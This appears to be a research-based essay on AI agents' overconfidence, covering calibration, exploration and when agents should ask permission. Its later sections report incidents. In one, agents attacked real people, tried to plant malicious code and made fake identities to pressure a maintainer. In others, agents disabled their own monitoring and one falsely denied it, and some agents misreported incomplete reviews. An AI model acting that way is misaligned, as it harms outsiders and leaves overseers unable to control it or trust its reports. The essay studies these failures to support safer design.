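Kaddour and colleagues also told the reviewing model to search for bugs before giving its estimate. The share of failed solutions that it rated at least 70% likely to succeed fell from 72% to 45%. Calibration error fell from 0.42 to 0.30 for GPT-5.2-Codex and from 0.37 to 0.24 for Claude Opus 4.5. The review cost about twice as much, at $0.52 per task instead of $0.23.

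A reviewer that lowers every estimate by the same amount will look better calibrated without having learned anything about the code. GPT-5.2-Codex did roughly this, lowering its confidence by 0.11 on good solutions and 0.12 on bad ones. Rescaling its original estimates to match its track record would have reduced its calibration error much further, to 0.01. Claude's confidence fell twice as far on bad solutions as on good ones, and Gemini's more than three times as far, so those two may have actually found faults. With only 100 tasks, the difference could be due to chance.

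Rescaling has limits too. An agent that succeeds on 35% of its tasks and always predicts a 35% chance of success is perfectly calibrated, but its forecasts don't help anyone decide which tasks to check. *Characterizing Overconfident Failure in LLM-Based Code Generation* (2026) reports that recalibration greatly reduced the error in the tested models' stated probabilities but left them hardly more informative than the overall success rate.

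Asking several models how a task will turn out is no substitute for a test. Kaddour and colleagues had three models predict the outcome of each task before any work began. The models agreed on 87% of the tasks, but their shared prediction was correct for only 13% of those.

### Where the optimism comes from

Barkan (2025), in *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, tested whether models choose sensibly which tasks to take on when failure carries a penalty. All the models were overconfident and chose poorly as a result, though their choices were roughly rational given their own estimates of success. The optimism was therefore in their estimates, not their decision rules. If it had been only in the decision rules, other people could at least have used the estimates. After seeing some of their own failures, some of the models became less overconfident and chose much better,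 while others did not.

There is little evidence that wishful thinking explains AI agents' optimism. In *Investigating Motivated Inference in Large Language Models*, Yongsatianchot and Marsella (2025) asked models from early 2025 for the probability of events that would be good or bad for a character in a story. The character's interests usually made no difference, except in some sports stories and in some cases where the instructions described the character as hopeful. With such instructions, Claude Opus 3.0 estimated a 50% chance at about 66% when the outcome was very desirable and 36% when it was very undesirable. The experiments didn't test models' forecasts of their own success, but they suggest that telling an agent to be hopeful can distort its forecasts.

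Kaddour and colleagues suggest that seeing a plausible solution also makes models overconfident. On one task, a model that had seen only the problem estimated a 45% chance of success and correctly identified the main risk. After seeing a neat-looking solution, the same model estimated 82%, but the solution failed. In all three models, estimates made before the work started distinguished successes from failures slightly better than ordinary reviews made afterwards, although the differences were again small enough to be due to chance.

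### Doubt in the middle of a task

If an agent's confidence fell whenever an attempt was going wrong, a developer could save money by stopping the attempt early. Kaddour and colleagues therefore asked agents to estimate their chance of success a quarter, half and three-quarters of the way through. Claude Opus 4.5's average estimate fell from 58% to 37% to 17%, below its actual success rate of 27%. But confidence fell by almost the same amount in attempts that went on to succeed as in those that failed, so an agent that gave up when its confidence dropped would have abandoned attempts that were going to succeed as well as those that were going to fail.

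In *Last Step Matters*, Li, Yu and colleagues (2026) found the same problem in long web searches and expert-level questions. They measured how often each confidence signal was higher for a successful attempt than for a failed one, where chance would give 50%. Halfway through an attempt, none of the signals exceeded 60% on average, and 90% of the way through, all were still below 70%. After the agent had finished, its stated confidence reached 85% on this measure.

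The main reason seems to be that agents change their approach. In one set of searches, 87% of attempts included at least one change, and the average was 8.5 changes. Low confidence in an approach is a poor predictor of the final result if the agent is about to drop that approach. Li and colleagues recommend letting the agent finish and starting again if its final confidence is low. In their experiments, this worked better than interrupting it.

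Other studies also cast doubt on the usefulness of mid-task estimates. In *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents*, Lin, Lan and colleagues (2026) found that agents' stated confidence did not consistently beat a simple formula based on the number of steps taken. They also found that averaging over whole runs can hide overconfidence that appears only late. In Barkan's tests, several leading models became more overconfident as they worked, the reverse of what Kaddour and colleagues saw. So developers can't correct for overconfidence by assuming that it always grows or always shrinks during a task.

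### Training agents to predict failure

Hathidara (2026), in *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?*, trained a small language model to state at every step its chance of eventually completing the task. The reward for a forecast c was

1 − (c − Y)²,

where Y is 1 if the attempt succeeds and 0 if it fails. This rule rewards honesty. If the true chance is 30%, an agent that says 30% can expect a reward of 0.79, while one that says 80% can expect 0.54. In a simulated household, training reduced the agent's calibration error from 0.42 to less than 0.12 without making it worse at its tasks.

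From the first step, the trained agent's forecasts identified which tasks it was likely to fail, but they were much worse at separating good attempts from bad ones at the same task. They are therefore more useful for deciding which tasks to hand to a person than for deciding when to stop. Hathidara also found that a formula using only the step number and output length did at least as well as the trained forecasts on recorded runs in two of three environments.

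Training a model to judge its own ability can change that ability, because the same model makes the forecast and does the work. *Capability Self-Assessment in Large Language Models* (Yang, Shirkavand and colleagues, 2026) compared two training methods and found that reinforcement learning gave the best balance between accurate self-assessment and retained skill. A model trained this way can pass questions it is likely to get wrong to a stronger model.

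A developer can leave the agent unchanged and train a separate forecaster to estimate whether it succeeded. Zhang, Xiong and Wu (2026), in *Agentic Confidence Calibration*, built one that uses 48 measurements from an agent's whole run, such as how sure it was of each word and how this changed between steps. On a set of very hard exam questions, calibration error fell from 0.66 with the agents' own estimates to 0.03 with the forecaster. But the chance of ranking a success above a failure rose only from 61% to 64%. On these questions, the forecaster had mainly learned how often the agents failed, and was only slightly better than the agents' own estimates at identifying which attempts failed.

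### Learning more from good news than from bad

Schubert, Jagadish and colleagues (2024), in *In-Context Learning Agents Are Asymmetric Belief Updaters*, had Claude 1.2 choose repeatedly between two slot machines in each of four imaginary casinos. They calculated that a better-than-expected result moved Claude's estimate of a machine's value 86% of the way towards that result, while a worse-than-expected one moved it only 8%. People in an earlier study had a similar but weaker bias. Seven other models of the time, including GPT-4, also learned unevenly.

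With these learning rates, an agent can overrate a bad machine. Suppose a machine pays 1 a quarter of the time and 0 otherwise, and the agent starts with an estimate of 0.5. One win raises the estimate to 0.93. It then takes eight losses in a row to bring it below 0.5, and the chance that the next eight plays are all losses is 10%. Over many plays the estimate averages about 0.78, when it should be 0.25. The agent therefore rates an untried machine, still at 0.5, below this one, even if the untried machine pays twice as often.

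The bias depended on who had made the choice. When the model also saw what the other machine would have paid, it learned more from that machine's losses than from its wins, so both biases favoured the choice it had made. The bias disappeared when the instructions said that someone else was playing. If current models behave the same way, a developer might get a fairer assessment of an agent's past results by presenting them as another agent's. This would need testing first, since the models studied are several generations old.

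Schubert and colleagues don't regard the bias as a simple defect, because much simpler agents that they trained purely to earn as much as possible in such tasks showed the same pattern. They also cite simulations in which favouring good news works best when rewards are rare, and favouring bad news works best when rewards are common.

### Overconfident agents that explore too little

Optimism about untried options encourages an agent to explore, whereas overconfidence in its current plan discourages exploration, so an overconfident agent can still explore too little.

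Suppose an agent gives its current approach a 73% chance of success when the true figure is 35%. Those were GPT-5.2-Codex's average estimate and actual success rate in Kaddour and colleagues' tests. The agent also knows of another approach and correctly gives it a 50% chance. It will keep to its current approach, which makes it 15 percentage points less likely to succeed. An exploration bonus would have to be more than 23 percentage points to make it switch, whereas a calibrated agent would switch without one.

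Experiments suggest that language-model agents explore too little. In *Failing to Explore*, JafariRaviz, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) gave leading models three kinds of task that required finding a good solution within a limited number of tries. The models explored too little and often did significantly worse than simple programs that explored for a while and then used the best option they had found. Giving the models more tries helped only slightly.

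Two changes did help. One was to split the tries among separate runs. In theory this should not help in these tasks, so the improvement suggests that a model in a single long run gets stuck on what it finds early. The other was to summarise the history periodically so that important discoveries didn't get lost. Both changes are easy to make without retraining the model.

Taking more actions does not always make an agent explore better. In *Look Before You Leap* (2026), agents could explore an unfamiliar environment for up to 100 steps without a task. A small model then used their findings to carry out tasks there. When the exploration was poor, the model could do worse than if it had started the tasks directly, perhaps because the notes it worked from were misleading or irrelevant.

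Training can also make agents explore less widely. According to *Why Do LLM Agents Fail in Exploring New Environments?* (2025), reinforcement learning on unfamiliar puzzles such as Sokoban raised an agent's chance of succeeding on a single attempt but lowered its chance of succeeding at least once in many attempts. Exploration bonuses in training are meant to prevent this, but they won't make the agent's forecasts more accurate, so developers have to address overconfidence separately.

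### Agents that assumed too much

During 2026, several organisations reported that agents had taken harmful actions nobody had asked for. An agent might do this because it wrongly assumes that it has permission, or that nobody can get hurt. It might also know that it lacks permission or could hurt someone, and act anyway. Better forecasts would help only when the agent is mistaken.

Some of Anthropic's incidents fit the first explanation. *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (Anthropic, 2026) describes three cases in which Claude models gained access to real computer systems during cybersecurity tests, and Anthropic later raised the count to four. According to Anthropic, the instructions in all of them described a simulation without internet access, but a configuration mistake had connected the models to the internet. A model in this position has good evidence that its actions are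 harmless.

An agent may have good evidence that it is in a simulation, but not enough to justify an attack. If an attack gains 1 in a simulation and loses 1,000 in the real world, the agent should be more than 99.9% sure that it is in a simulation before attacking. An agent that attacks when it is 95% sure loses about 49 on average.

The incident at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, is harder to explain in this way. AISI's *Incident Report* states that the institute tests models with access to the open internet and some safety filters off, to see what they can do. In July 2026, agents in one such test acted against real people and organisations. *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (Axios, 2026) counts 19 attempted actions against outsiders, including an attempt to put malicious code into an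 open-source project. *AI Security Institute flags ‘unsanctioned incident’ during cyber testing* (Dunton, 2026) reports that agents also created fake online identities to press the project's maintainer to approve the code. AISI did not know at first how far the agents had believed they were in a fictional test.

The testers had made an optimistic assumption too. Cyber Daily quotes AISI as saying that it had not been clear that models with alignment training needed explicit instructions against such conduct. AISI had also set up some tasks incorrectly, and their lack of an apparent solution may have pushed the agents towards extreme measures. But Scientific American reports that some agents exceeded their instructions even when they could have completed the task as intended, so the faulty tasks can't be the whole explanation.

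AISI later replayed the scenario with Claude Mythos 5 and reported the results in *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (October 2026). Telling the model that the target was a real, unrelated person did not lower the rate of attacks. When AISI asked the model separately, it often said that attacking would be harmful. If the main cause had been a belief that nobody could get hurt, correcting that belief should have reduced the attacks. An agent that gives harm no weight in its decisions will behave the same however likely it thinks it is that the target is real.

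The model may not have believed what AISI told it, so the replay doesn't rule out optimistic belief as one cause. But newer Claude models in the replay said more often that they were being tested, and they attacked less. If thinking "this is only a test" were enough to cause attacks, those models should have attacked more. This comparison is only suggestive, because they differ from Mythos 5 in other ways. Researchers could test this more directly by asking each model, in the same run, how likely the target is to be real, and comparing the attack rates of models that give high and low figures.

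OpenAI's cases raise the same question about permission. By mid-October 2026, it had published 19 cases of misbehaving agents, according to Fortune's *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents...* (October 2026). Later that month, OpenAI described two cases in which agents had treated routine instructions as permission to weaken its safety monitoring, according to ABC News's *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (October 2026). OpenAI thought harmless over-persistence might be the cause but had no satisfying explanation. One agent falsely denied what it had done, which is hard to reconcile with an honest belief that it had permission.

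Concealment also appears in *Documented AI Agent Incidents*, a catalogue that scores each case for overreach and deception and lists 25 cases that involved both. ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic admit rogue AI agents did more than first thought* reports that the two companies put much of the blame for the agents' behaviour on small operational mistakes and on tasks that were extremely difficult or impossible.

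### What agents leave out of their reports

An agent can also make its user too optimistic. In *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (November 2026), OpenAI reported that its new models took fewer improper actions in simulated office work than GPT-6 Astra. But in two tests they more often failed to mention an obstacle that had blocked their work, such as a missing file. Extra instructions in OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, substantially reduced these omissions.

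Other developers' agents also leave things out. The Tara Research Team (2026), in *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, asked agents built on 12 models to review sets of files. In 67.9% of runs, the agent did not read every file. In 80.4% of those incomplete runs, its final report either claimed a full review or didn't mention the gap, so over half of all runs ended in a misleading report. Agents that falsely claimed a full review missed planted defects about 1.8 times as often as agents that had read everything.

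These omissions don't show that the agent overestimated its work, because it may have had an accurate record of what it had skipped. The remedy is also different from calibration. A program can compare the files listed in the request with those the agent opened, and show the user any difference without asking the agent for its opinion.

### When an agent should stop and ask

Developers have published guidance on what their models should assume. In its January 2026 constitution for Claude, Anthropic asks the model to be especially careful before concluding that a situation is unreal or that a safeguard doesn't apply. It also advises Claude that pausing for confirmation is usually most worthwhile just before a destructive action. In its *Model Spec*, OpenAI asks agents to stay within a scope the user has agreed to and to prefer steps they can undo. Microsoft's draft code for its own models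 is stricter, requiring a model to fail a task rather than work around the rules, according to THE Journal's *Microsoft Drafts AI Code of Conduct, Emphasizes Human Control* (September 2026). Microsoft had not yet used the draft in training.

All three companies therefore ask the agent to be cautious about permission and irreversible harm, but leave it free to be bold in how it tackles the task. Anthropic and OpenAI also recognise that asking questions causes delay, especially in long tasks when the user is away, and both encourage the model to keep working where it can do so safely.

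The trade-off can be put as a simple rule. If c is the agent's credence that it has permission, L is the loss if it doesn't, and k is the cost of asking, the agent should ask when

(1 − c) × L > k.

Suppose a question costs 1. The table gives the expected loss from going ahead without asking.

| Step | Loss if not permitted | Expected loss if c = 95% | Expected loss if c = 99.9% |
|---|---|---|---|
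| Edit a file that has a backup | 2 | 0.1 | 0.002 |
| Email a customer | 100 | 5 | 0.1 |
| Delete the only copy of a file | 1,000 | 50 | 1 |

An agent that is 95% confident should edit the file without asking, but ask before it sends the email or deletes the file. If overconfidence raises that to 99.9%, it will send the email without asking and see no clear reason to ask about the deletion. A rule that relies on the agent's own estimate is therefore weakest when the agent is overconfident. Developers can avoid this by requiring the agent to ask before certain kinds of step, such as deletions, payments and messages to outsiders, however sure it is.

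Requiring a question before every step would do more harm than good. Suppose a task has 40 steps, of which 38 are like the file edit and two are like the deletion. Asking about all 40 gives a loss of 40. Asking only about the two deletions gives a loss of 2 from the questions and an expected loss of 3.8 from the edits, for a total of 5.8. A user who gets 40 questions may also start approving them without reading, and then the questions about the deletions offer no protection.

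Even asking an agent to report its uncertainty may make it slightly less successful. *Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents* (2026) compares three ways of doing this. The average success rate fell from 28.6% with the simplest method to 27.0% with the most elaborate, which was designed to help agents decide when to ask for clarification. That small loss is acceptable if the questions prevent serious mistakes, but not for work that a user can easily check and redo.

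This guidance works only if the agent acts on it, and AISI's replay suggests that an agent can recognise a harm and still cause it. Giving the agent the right assumptions is therefore not enough when a step could do serious harm. Developers also need to withhold the access that step requires until a person approves it.
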